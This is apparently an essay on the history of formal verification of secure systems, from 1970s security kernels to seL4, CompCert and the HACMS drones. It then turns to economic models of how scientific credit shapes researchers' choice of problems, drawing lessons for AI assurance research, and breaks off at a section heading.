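In the 1960s the armed forces began to buy time-sharing computers, which several people could use at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes the danger that a user without clearance might reach secret data held in the same machine. Testers who tried to break into such systems succeeded every time, even after expensive repairs. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force estimated that working around the problem cost $100 million a year. It recommended building a security kernel, a small core program that checks every request for data. If engineers could prove the kernel correct, the security of the data would not depend on the rest of the operating system.

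David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked for the defence contractor Mitre, wrote the definition of security that most of these projects used. Its two main rules are that a program may not read data classified above its clearance, and may not write to a file classified below any data it can read. The second rule stops a malicious program from copying top-secret data into an unclassified file. If a system starts in a secure state and every operation preserves the rules, the system stays secure, so engineers can check the operations one at a time.

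In 1973 SRI, a Californian research institute, began work on the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS. The specification alone filled 400 pages. Seven years later the team suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because it had proved very little about the code. A group at UCLA chose a smaller target, a kernel for running Unix securely, and tried to verify the code itself, but never finished. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel, while Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that it completed 20 percent of the proofs after five person-years.

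The most important practical project was Autodin II, a secure network for the Department of Defense. The department called for bids without properly defining "kernel" or saying what formal verification would require, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network fell two and a half years behind schedule, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional design based on encryption.

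The tools of the time were crude, and Bell and LaPadula's rules also didn't suit real computers. Printing software has to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the printer, which breaks the second rule. Engineers had to exempt such programs and then prove separately that they never mixed the two kinds of data. A system could also obey both rules and still leak secrets. Suppose a top-secret program opens an unclassified file for reading, which the rules allow. While the file is open, the computer stops other programs from writing to it. An unclassified program can keep trying to write, and each success or failure gives it one binary digit of secret information. Engineers found that they could slow such leaks but not remove them all.

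In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responds to every request by lowering all data to the lowest classification. He claimed that it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem even though it protected nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, but the example raises the problem of a system that meets its specification without serving its purpose.

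### The top grade of the Orange Book

In 1985 the Department of Defense issued the definitive version of the Orange Book, its criteria for grading secure computers from D up to A1. Planners had expected the highest grades to require proofs about a system's code, but probably fewer than 200 people could do this work, and each verified only two to six lines a day. That rate came from the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines and one of the few early verification projects to be completed. At the same rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken 33 to 100 person-years.

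A1 therefore required a proof only that the design obeyed the definition of security. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built the theorem prover used in SRI's early work, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the finished program might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of SRI thought design proofs were more worthwhile than code proofs. He argued that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had evaluated a system, its maker would be three or four versions ahead.

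In 1985, Honeywell's SCOMP became the first system to earn an A1 rating. It sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over the next grade down. The company stopped its formal verification work.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, had a more ambitious plan for its VAX machines. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel meant to meet the A1 requirements while running the standard applications of two existing operating systems. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements. Digital began the project in 1981 and started full tests with outside users in late 1989. The tests went well, and the team was confident of an A1 rating, although it had not finished the formal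 specification. Digital then cancelled the kernel. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that selling it would lose the company money. The kernel ran on ageing hardware and did not support Ethernet, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. Export controls would also have blocked many foreign sales.

SCOMP and the VAX kernel failed commercially rather than technically. Government buyers asked for high security, then waived the requirement when they saw the price. Evaluation could also take years. Blacker, a set of network security devices, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of scrutiny, and by then computing had changed. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's grades were explicitly for standalone computers, while customers increasingly wanted networks.

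European observers thought the American systems were too complex. The Orange Book reserved its highest level of assurance for systems with elaborate security functions, so a simple system could not earn the top grade however thoroughly its makers verified it. European governments graded functions and assurance separately so that engineers could apply proof to simpler systems, and the later international standard largely followed them. These observers had studied the American programme closely, and their conclusion is the best support in this history for starting with narrow systems. But it was an untested judgement about why the American projects had struggled.

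### Do small proofs add up to large ones?

While this work was under way, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use it. Nobody would do that with thousands of lines of tedious logic about a program. People would have to take a computer's verdict on faith, and they might then remove the safeguards they had built in case the program failed.

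De Millo and colleagues also attacked the idea that researchers could start small. Supporters of verification expected to prove simple algorithms first and more complicated ones later, until they could prove a large system by combining the proofs of its parts. De Millo and colleagues accepted proofs of small algorithms but saw no way to get from them to proofs of production software. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, while a real system's can be as long as the system itself and may change every day. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, used more than 3,000 pay rates. They also saw no reason why the proof of one program should help with another that differed by a single line. In AI assurance terms, they predicted close to zero transfer from narrow systems to hard ones.

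The paper still annoys people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, wrote that a colleague had complained about it to the editor of a collection of classic papers. Leslie Lamport, who later created the TLA+ language that Amazon's engineers used, responded at the time with a *Letter to the Editor*. Looking back, he said the paper made excellent observations but objected that it compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only naive supporters believed in, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

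In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare (1996), a pioneer of program proving, asks why software worked so well without it. Researchers had warned for twenty years that errors would limit the size of software unless programmers used proof. Programmers rarely did, yet telephone exchanges ran reliably on tens of millions of lines of code. Hoare cites an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to computers, of which only about ten were due to software errors. He credits careful management, design reviews, testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and over-engineering. As an example of over-engineering, some systems run checking programs that reset any suspicious record to a safe value, which can lengthen the time between crashes from hours to months. This method is acceptable in a telephone network, where a reset may lose an occasional call, but not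 in air traffic control, where it could lose an aircraft's record.

Hoare did not think the research had been wasted. Programmers had adopted several ideas that it produced or helped to justify, such as checking that each variable holds the right type of data. IBM's managers agreed to ban jumps from one part of a program to another after a theorem showed programmers could always do without them. His advice for the future supports both sides of the argument about narrow systems. He wanted theorists to aim about twenty years ahead of industrial practice. But he also urged specialists in proof to concentrate on the most critical parts of real systems, such as recovery from a partial failure, and he thought practice improved theory faster than theory improved practice. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, observed that one could still ask Hoare's question two decades later.

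In 2003 Hoare proposed the verifying compiler as a grand challenge for computing research. It would automatically check that a program meets its specification before anyone runs it. Researchers approached this goal through small experiments. In an early experiment, several groups used different tools to check existing handwritten proofs about Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card. Most programmers still use compilers that check far less than Hoare had in mind.

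### seL4 and CompCert

In 2009 an Australian team finished what the UCLA group had attempted thirty years earlier. Its kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the functions that need unrestricted hardware access. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

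As in the B method used for the Paris Metro, the team proved that each more detailed description of the kernel conforms to the more abstract one before it. The most abstract description might specify only that the kernel picks some task that is ready to run. A second would specify how it chooses, and the C code implements that choice with particular data structures in memory. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct. It also left out 1,200 lines of start-up code, so Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible for seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified.

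The proof took about 20 person-years: 11 for seL4 itself and nine for tools and methods that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Student projects and a conversion to another type of processor had already found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found 144 more. With 250 working days in a year, 11 person-years for 7,500 lines comes to about three lines a day, no faster than in the early 1980s. But the team had proved a great deal about each line, and the kernel was nearly as fast as the best unverified ones. The UCLA group had needed simplifications that made its kernel ten times slower. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take six person-years to prove.

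CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, was cheaper. Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French computing research institute, proved that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program says. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compare its cost with that of other verified systems:

| System | What it is | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
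| seL4 | microkernel | 10,000 and 480,000 | 13, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 together | 3 |
| FSCQ | file system | 24,000 together | under 5 |
| CertiKOS | program that runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 and 18,500 | 1 |
| Quark | web browser | 5,500 together | 0.5 |

The figure for seL4's proof is higher than in 2009 because the team later proved more. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report proofs that the kernel enforces its access rules and that its machine instructions match the C code. The second proof removed the need to trust the compiler. Quark took only half a person-year because its developers verified just a small layer of code that controls what the browser's unverified parts can do. They did not try to specify a whole browser, which Dodds considers impossible.

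Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. One sentence can state what a correct compiler does, but a correct kernel takes longer to describe. A compiler also works in separate stages, so Leroy could prove more than ten of them correct independently. This contradicts the 1979 prediction that large proofs would not be sums of small ones. The prediction held up better for seL4, where a change to one part of memory can affect any other. The seL4 team spent much of its time proving that every operation preserved more than 150 facts about the whole kernel.

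The other predictions from 1979 also had mixed results. One was that no system flexible enough for real work could be verified, but the seL4 team verified one. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such a proof, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, but a small program can check every step instead. They underestimated how much of a proof would survive a revision, at least for simple changes. The seL4 team added one function in a day and updated the proof in less than a person-week. Another change affected under 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

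Independent testing gives some idea of how much the proofs improved reliability. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues reported using randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. CompCert had a few, but they were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in its description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

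### The HACMS vehicles

DARPA, which later funded the PDF work, wanted to know whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. It funded a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out. Fisher and colleagues, who worked on HACMS, write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the funding decision. The researchers developed their methods on vehicles whose designs were open to everyone involved, and specialists then applied the methods to military or commercial vehicles. For aircraft, the programme began with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

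A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to the source code and documents. It found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers could cut off the quadcopter's operator mid-flight and take control.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would ignore any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that every valid message it received would eventually take effect. When the red team returned for another six weeks, it could not break in.

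In the next phase, the researchers added a camera program running on Linux, which they did not verify. They used seL4 to separate it from the flight-critical software and gave the red team complete control of the Linux side. The red team could destroy the camera program, even while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed against the Boeing helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

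These results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers added authentication, replaced its operating software and changed its programming language. A fairer test would have included a second quadcopter that good engineers had rebuilt on the same budget without formal methods. DARPA also barred the red team from attacking the hardware or using attacks that required physical access, and the team's failure to break in during six weeks doesn't show that nobody could do so in a year.

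HACMS also depended on limiting what the engineers verified. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying all of a system's code. They also advise against verifying code that already exists, since programmers who know they will need a proof can make choices that simplify the proof. Fisher was later chosen to lead ARIA, a British research agency that has treated HACMS as a precedent for its work on AI.

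### How much the history can show

Comparing the military's failures with the industrial successes doesn't show that narrow projects work better, because failures of the two kinds of project aren't equally well recorded. The military's failures were large and publicly funded, and historians later interviewed the participants, so those failures are well documented. Abandoned narrow projects are mostly missing from the industrial record.

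Suppose companies start 100 narrow projects and 10 succeed, while governments start 10 ambitious ones and 2 succeed. Anyone who looks only at successes will see five times as many narrow projects, even though the ambitious ones were twice as likely to succeed. In reality, either kind of project could have the higher success rate.

The seL4 team had much the same goal as the UCLA group, but it also had tools that had improved over thirty years. Some of that improvement came from work on manageable problems. Many proof tools rely on solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Researchers enter their solvers in a regular competition for solving the most formulas from a shared set. When Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran past winners on the same computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.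 The first completed proof of a kernel's code, in the 1980s, also covered a very small system, an idealised kernel of 320 lines.

Ambitious projects, including some that failed, also contributed to later work. The seL4 team followed the UCLA group in proving that detailed descriptions match abstract ones. SRI had used Boyer and Moore's theorem prover for its secure systems, and the chip maker AMD used the prover's successor, ACL2, to verify its arithmetic circuits. Tools partly developed for much harder problems therefore helped with narrow ones like Intel's. Military sponsorship did not always help. The government made developers convert its approved tools to run on Multics, an old time-sharing system, and then restricted the tools' export. Stephen Walker, who had run the Defense Department's computer security programme, complained that this used up everyone's energy without advancing the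 technology.

seL4 can be cited both for and against ambitious verification. Its team proved nearly everything about the kernel's behaviour, which was more than anyone had managed for a practical operating system kernel. But the kernel was tiny, ran on a single processor and left as much as possible to other programs, and its designers simplified it to make the proof easier. CompCert combined a similarly demanding property with a system that had a clear boundary. PSOS and Autodin II were ambitious in both the property and the system, and neither produced a verified system. These results suggest that researchers should keep the system small, but give them little reason to choose modest properties. The UCLA project is an exception, since its kernel was also small and the project still fell short.

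A fair comparison would start with a list of projects drawn up when they began, including those later abandoned. Judges who did not know the outcomes would separately rate how ambitious each project's system and property were. The study would compare projects from the same period with similar budgets and follow them for decades. It would also credit projects for tools that other people used, since otherwise one like PSOS would count as a complete failure. No such study seems to exist, and there may be too few large projects for one to give a clear answer.

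The history of these projects is better evidence of what can work than of how to divide a research budget. It also suggests a drawback of favouring tractable problems too strictly. In 2004, when work on seL4 was starting, a full proof of a practical kernel was beyond existing methods, and no customer was offering to pay for one. A funder that supported only tractable problems would have rejected the project, and HACMS would have lost one of the two systems that led DARPA to fund it.

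## Why researchers crowd onto prominent problems

The seL4 team spent years on a proof that no customer had offered to buy. Academic researchers can take on such work because they work partly for credit. Several researchers have modelled how competition for credit affects which problems scientists choose. In these models, self-interested scientists often crowd onto the same problem, which may be hard or easy.

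### Joining a race

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who must decide whether to leave their everyday research and race to solve one important problem. Joining takes a fixed amount of time or money, for example to learn a technique or equip a laboratory. Those who join also give up the rewards of their everyday work until the race ends. The first to solve the problem gets the whole prize. Scientists differ in their "scientific capital", which includes ability, money and staff, and someone with twice as much capital as a rival is twice as likely to win.

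Let V be the prize, d the difficulty of the problem, x the cost of neglecting everyday work and F the cost of joining. If a scientist has capital h and everyone in the race has H between them, the scientist's expected gain is

(V − dx) × h/H − F.

Bergstrom and colleagues describe three specialists in ancient languages who could try to decode symbols found in an Australian cave. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. With the paper's other figures (V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4), each competitor's expected gain is 15 times their share of the competitors' total capital, minus 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, since Bob would expect to lose by joining it. Bergstrom and colleagues think this is less likely, because Bob has more capital and would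 lose much less than Carol by joining as the third competitor.

Bob gains by joining, but his decision may leave everyone else worse off. Alice working alone would expect to gain 11, while she and Bob together expect only 7, because most of what Bob hopes to win would have gone to Alice anyway. His joining does cut the expected time to a solution, d/H, from 0.5 to 0.33. This makes up for the loss of 4 only if society loses more than 24 per unit of delay. If it loses more than 57, Carol should join as well, but she still has no reason to. The same prize can attract too many scientists to one problem and too few to another, depending on how urgently society needs the answer.

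Academics can also publish partial results, and Bergstrom and colleagues find that this can slow down a solution. Some scientists may take the credit for the easy early stages and then leave, when they would have stayed to the end if they could publish only a complete solution.

### Dividing the credit

*Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2022) models researchers choosing among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. Under the most natural rule for assigning credit, a project's credit is proportional to its importance and is split equally among everyone who succeeds at it. The paper shows that this rule generally does not lead researchers to spread themselves across projects in the way that is best for the community.

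In an invented example, two researchers each choose one of two problems. Problem A is worth 10 to the community, and each researcher who tries it has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Problem B is worth 4, and each has a 90 percent chance. If both solve the same problem, they share the credit equally.

Suppose two researchers each choose between problem A, worth 10 units of credit, and problem B, worth 4. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of solving A and a 90 percent chance of solving B, and they share the credit equally if they choose the same problem. If both choose A, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will solve it, so they expect 7.5 in total, or 3.75 each. A researcher who switched to B would expect 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so neither switches, even though one switching would raise the expected total to 5 + 3.6 = 8.6. The second researcher on A adds only 2.5 to the total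 but expects 3.75 under equal sharing, and the other 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's credit.

The community can solve this by giving B slightly more credit than it deserves. If B carries credit of 4.5, a researcher who works on it alone expects 4.05, more than 3.75, so one of them moves. Favouring one researcher also works. If the more famous of the two gets all the credit whenever both solve the same problem, the other expects only 2.5 from A and moves to B. Kleinberg and Oren prove that either kind of unfairness, between projects or between people, can lead self-interested researchers to the best arrangement. Bergstrom and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which adjusting the credit is not enough.

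Now suppose A is much harder, so each researcher has only a 10 percent chance of solving it. Both choose B and expect 1.98 each, because switching to A would lower a researcher's expected reward to 1. Their expected total is 3.96, but it would be 4.6 if one of them worked on A.

| Chance of solving A | Total if both choose A | Total if both choose B | Total if they split up | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
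| 50 percent | 7.5 | 3.96 | 8.6 | both A |
| 10 percent | 1.9 | 3.96 | 4.6 | both B |

To get one of them to work on the harder version of A, the community would have to give it credit of more than 19.8, about twice its real importance. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), Kleinberg and Oren's main finding is that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved. Giving difficult problems more prestige than they seem to deserve is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

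The same rule for sharing credit crowds researchers onto the harder problem in one case and the easier problem in the other. If the chance of solving A is between about 20 and 47 percent, the researchers split up without any adjustment. If better tools raise that chance from 10 to 50 percent, both researchers move from B to A, even though the credit system hasn't changed.

In this model, credit in proportion to a problem's importance doesn't draw researchers to harder problems, because a low chance of success puts them off. So if credit does draw them to AI systems that nobody yet knows how to verify, the field might be rewarding work on those systems more than their importance warrants, or rewarding work that falls well short of a solution.

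### When several winners get full credit

Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student project report, restate Kleinberg and Oren's result that when researchers share credit equally, their self-interested choices achieve at least half the value of the best arrangement. But Carmon and colleagues doubt that real credit is shared equally, because when two groups publish very similar results at about the same time, each gets more than half the recognition it would have received alone.

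If everyone who solves a problem gets full credit, the community's loss from crowding has no limit. Suppose ten researchers choose among ten problems, and each is certain to solve the one they choose. Nine of the problems are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 1.01. Everyone chooses the tenth, so the community gets 1.01 instead of the 10.01 it would get if each researcher chose a different problem. A small penalty for duplication does not help much, because a slightly more valuable tenth problem would attract everyone again.

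Evidence from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, suggests that credit in practice is closer to this second rule. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams whose rivals published first received 21 percent fewer citations.

Scientists seem to greatly overestimate how much they lose by being scooped. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) reports on a survey of 877 structural biologists, who put their chance of being scooped at 27 percent, when it was 3 percent. They also expected a scooped project to get 59 percent fewer citations. This exaggerated fear may help spread scientists across problems. When Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for being scooped to the model with equal sharing, the worst possible ratio of the best arrangement's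 value to the actual one's fell from 2 to below 1.5, at least for equally able researchers.

### Scarce prizes and risky projects

Competition can also push researchers directly toward difficult projects. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, model scientists choosing how risky a project to attempt. Riskier projects fail more often but produce more valuable results when they succeed. Only the most valuable results win prizes, such as university jobs or places in elite journals. If everyone chose equally safe projects, one scientist could beat the rest by choosing a slightly riskier one. All of them have this incentive, so the whole field takes more risk. In a very large field with enough prizes for 30 percent of its members, every scientist chooses a project with a 30 percent chance of success.

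Junior scientists who need a job have to compete for space in elite journals, but established ones can stay out. Suppose an ordinary journal accepts every successful study, while an elite journal has room for studies from only a quarter of the field. If an elite paper is worth twice as much as an ordinary one, half the scientists attempt projects with a 50 percent chance of success and the other half choose safe projects. If it is worth five times as much, everyone attempts projects with a 25 percent chance of success. Raising the value of an elite paper therefore attracts more competitors and makes each take more risk.

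Gross and Bergstrom provide the best theoretical support for the idea that credit draws researchers to hard cases, particularly early in their careers. But the effect depends on judges who can tell how valuable a result is. As their judgements become less reliable, scientists have less reason to take risks. Gross and Bergstrom also say that competition offsets caution. Scientists are rewarded for results rather than effort, so without competition, those who dislike risk would choose projects that are likely to work.

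The contest also rewards only success, so a project like SRI's unfinished secure operating system would win nothing.

### Races to solve protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether important problems attract more competition and how competition affects the quality of the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit protein structures. Most of these scientists use X-ray crystallography: they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein began with 128,876 structures found this way, deposited between 1971 and 2018, and kept 20,434, mainly by choosing papers that presented a single structure and taking only the first structure of each protein.

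To estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone solved its structure, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. This measure is rough, since the predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations. Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. To measure quality, they combined technical scores for the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles.

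Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of about 60 percent. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. These differences partly reflect which laboratories work on which proteins. Among structures from the same lead scientist, the gap in quality was about a quarter smaller, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

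Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality without any racing. Adjusting for protein size made little difference. Hill and Stein also examined structural genomics groups, government-funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins. These teams had less reason to race, since only about 20 percent of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. Their quality fell less for promising proteins than other teams' did, whereas it should have fallen just as much if difficulty were the only cause.

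Those teams may also have differed from other laboratories in different ways, so Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how promising or competitive a project appeared. Researchers expected more competition on promising projects, and those who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which costs an estimated $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

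Hill and Stein's results are strong evidence that competition for credit makes scientists rush their work on prominent problems. The evidence of crowding is weaker, because even the most promising structures were in races only slightly more than 10 percent of the time, and several teams may be warranted on an important problem. Hill and Stein ranked proteins by expected citations rather than difficulty, so their results don't show that credit attracts scientists to hard problems.

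Structural genomics offers one model for funding useful work that brings little credit. According to Kellogg Insight, the US government's Protein Structure Initiative paid laboratories from 2000 to 2015 to work through lists of proteins without encouraging them to write many papers. A funder could pay for assurance of narrow AI systems in the same way.

### How reviewers treat novel work

Researchers usually need a grant to start an ambitious project, and reviewers may prefer safer ones. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals about endocrine disease, assigned at random from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. The researchers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

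Evaluators gave higher scores to more novel proposals up to a point, but marked down the most novel ones. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a 10-point scale across the range of expertise. The effect of novelty was similar in size. The random assignment makes the expertise result causal. Novelty is part of the proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues could not assign it at random. They tried to adjust for other differences but could not rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects.

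*Peer review*, a study of how grant reviewers respond to risk, provides similar evidence. Among proposals of moderate to high quality, the risks reviewers saw affected scores more than the strengths did.

Journals seem to treat novelty differently. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and measured novelty by whether a manuscript cited unusual combinations of journals. The average acceptance rate was 32 percent, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. But journals favoured manuscripts with mostly conventional citations by much more, 19.9 points. A manuscript could do well on both measures by adding a few unusual combinations to otherwise familiar sources.

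The difference between grants and journals may arise because grant reviewers have to trust that a very novel project will work, while journal reviewers can see the results. A researcher could therefore have trouble funding an ambitious verification project but receive a lot of credit for completing it.

Boudreau and colleagues' finding limits the claim that credit draws researchers to impressive hard cases, since researchers who can't get a grant may never start on them. It is consistent with Hill and Stein's result, because a prominent problem need not require a novel approach. Together, the two effects could push researchers toward well-known problems and familiar methods. In AI assurance, researchers might crowd onto a popular benchmark and make many small improvements that aren't especially ambitious.

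### What verification researchers say

None of these studies covered formal verification. The evidence about incentives in that field comes mostly from people who have worked in it, and they disagree about which way the incentives push.

In *Verification is Engineering*, a talk about his team's work at Galois, Joey Dodds (2020) told fellow specialists to be careful how they used their academic status and to "balance being impressive with being accessible". He added that many of the most successful applications of formal methods had not been called formal methods. If so, the specialists behind them may have received less credit than they would have for a famous theorem.

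Joey Dodds also described how his team had grown. Two years earlier, it had the equivalent of one full-time engineer, had verified about 400 lines of fairly simple algorithms, and had tools that could not handle large programs. By 2020 it had about six engineers and had verified about 20,000 lines, including handwritten assembly code, or roughly eight times as many lines per engineer. This is a company's account of its own progress, but it fits the idea that methods mature through use on manageable systems. Within a project, however, Dodds told engineers to deal with the greatest risks first and to start with the last 10 percent of the code, which programmers joke takes as long as all the rest.

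Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, has the opposite complaint about academia. He worked on formal methods at Eindhoven University in the 1990s but decided against making a career of it because he felt that academics had too little interest in moving beyond toy problems, and that neither industry nor its regulators were demanding more. In his view, a problem too large to fit in a conference paper is usually not worthwhile for an academic to work on. He went into industry instead, and later had enough money to write papers of any length.

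Holtman wants AI safety researchers to specify a few useful safety properties and develop the design and its proof together, in small steps. But he objects to problems that stay small because of how academics publish. His objection resembles the complaint that AI safety researchers are streetlighting, or choosing problems that are easy to study over ones that matter more.

These are two people's impressions, and Holtman's is of one field in the 1990s. But both could be right, because an academic can simplify a system until an elegant proof fits in a paper, and colleagues will admire the proof even though the system is a toy. Nobody relies on the toy, so the method does not improve through use. Verifying a narrow system that people rely on, such as a metro line's control software, can take months of work on requirements, most of which would interest few academic reviewers. Researchers can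 therefore neglect useful narrow systems even when their colleagues give plenty of credit for easy problems.

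## Two opposite complaints about incentives in AI safety

Holtman and Joey Dodds had opposite worries about formal methods, and both worries also come up in AI safety. One complaint is that rewards draw researchers to the largest language models and away from small systems they could assure now. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) makes the opposite complaint about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks the field favours people who work on easy problems.

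### The pull toward the largest models

Suppose a doctoral student can either verify a small neural network that controls an insulin pump or test whether the newest chatbot flatters its users. The chatbot study may take a few weeks, and journalists might write about it. Reviewers will recognise the chatbot, and a company that builds chatbots may offer the student a job. Verifying the insulin pump's network offers few of these rewards.

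*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a review of research up to January 2023, concluded that AI publishing mainly rewarded best-case performance, sometimes to the complete exclusion of robustness. Assurance depends on how a system behaves at its worst. The review also noted that formal verification of neural networks had begun to make progress on smaller models. Some researchers wanted to simplify AI systems so that engineers could verify them, since simple models match complex ones in some domains. This is informed opinion based on wide reading, and the review did not measure how rewards affect researchers' choice of problem.

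### Which models researchers study

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that most papers testing language models don't use the best one available. If prestige alone decided what researchers studied, most papers would use it. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and compared the models in 12,668 of them using an index of general capability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate them. Among 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

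Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose these models, but suggest publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons. Some teams tested a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini, when the full model was already available. The study covered applied fields, so alignment researchers may choose differently. GPT-4o mini is still a large, opaque system that nobody can verify, so researchers can test models far behind the frontier and still neglect systems small enough to assure.

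Individual safety papers show how far the meaning of "small" has shifted. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, classes models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights as small-scale, although verification tools cannot usefully handle even a few billion. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the cost of safety training across languages, uses the most capable model in each of four families, with between 27 billion and 72 billion weights. The reason is scientific and unrelated to prestige, since smaller models follow instructions less well in languages other than English, which would have distorted the comparison.

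Researchers may also avoid small models because they expect the results not to carry over to large ones, but they can be wrong. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a language model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Earlier studies found them unreliable for small models, so researchers concluded they had to experiment on large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the problem to settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the model. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, it could not find a reliable scaling law. It found a rough law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. The smallest models had four million weights and trained in under an hour on one graphics processor.

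Even then, small errors grew when the team extrapolated to larger models. The experiments were also about how well models learn to predict text, so they don't show that assurance methods would transfer. But they do show a recent case where researchers gave up on small systems too early, because of a problem that turned out to be fixable.

### What reviewers, funders and employers ask for

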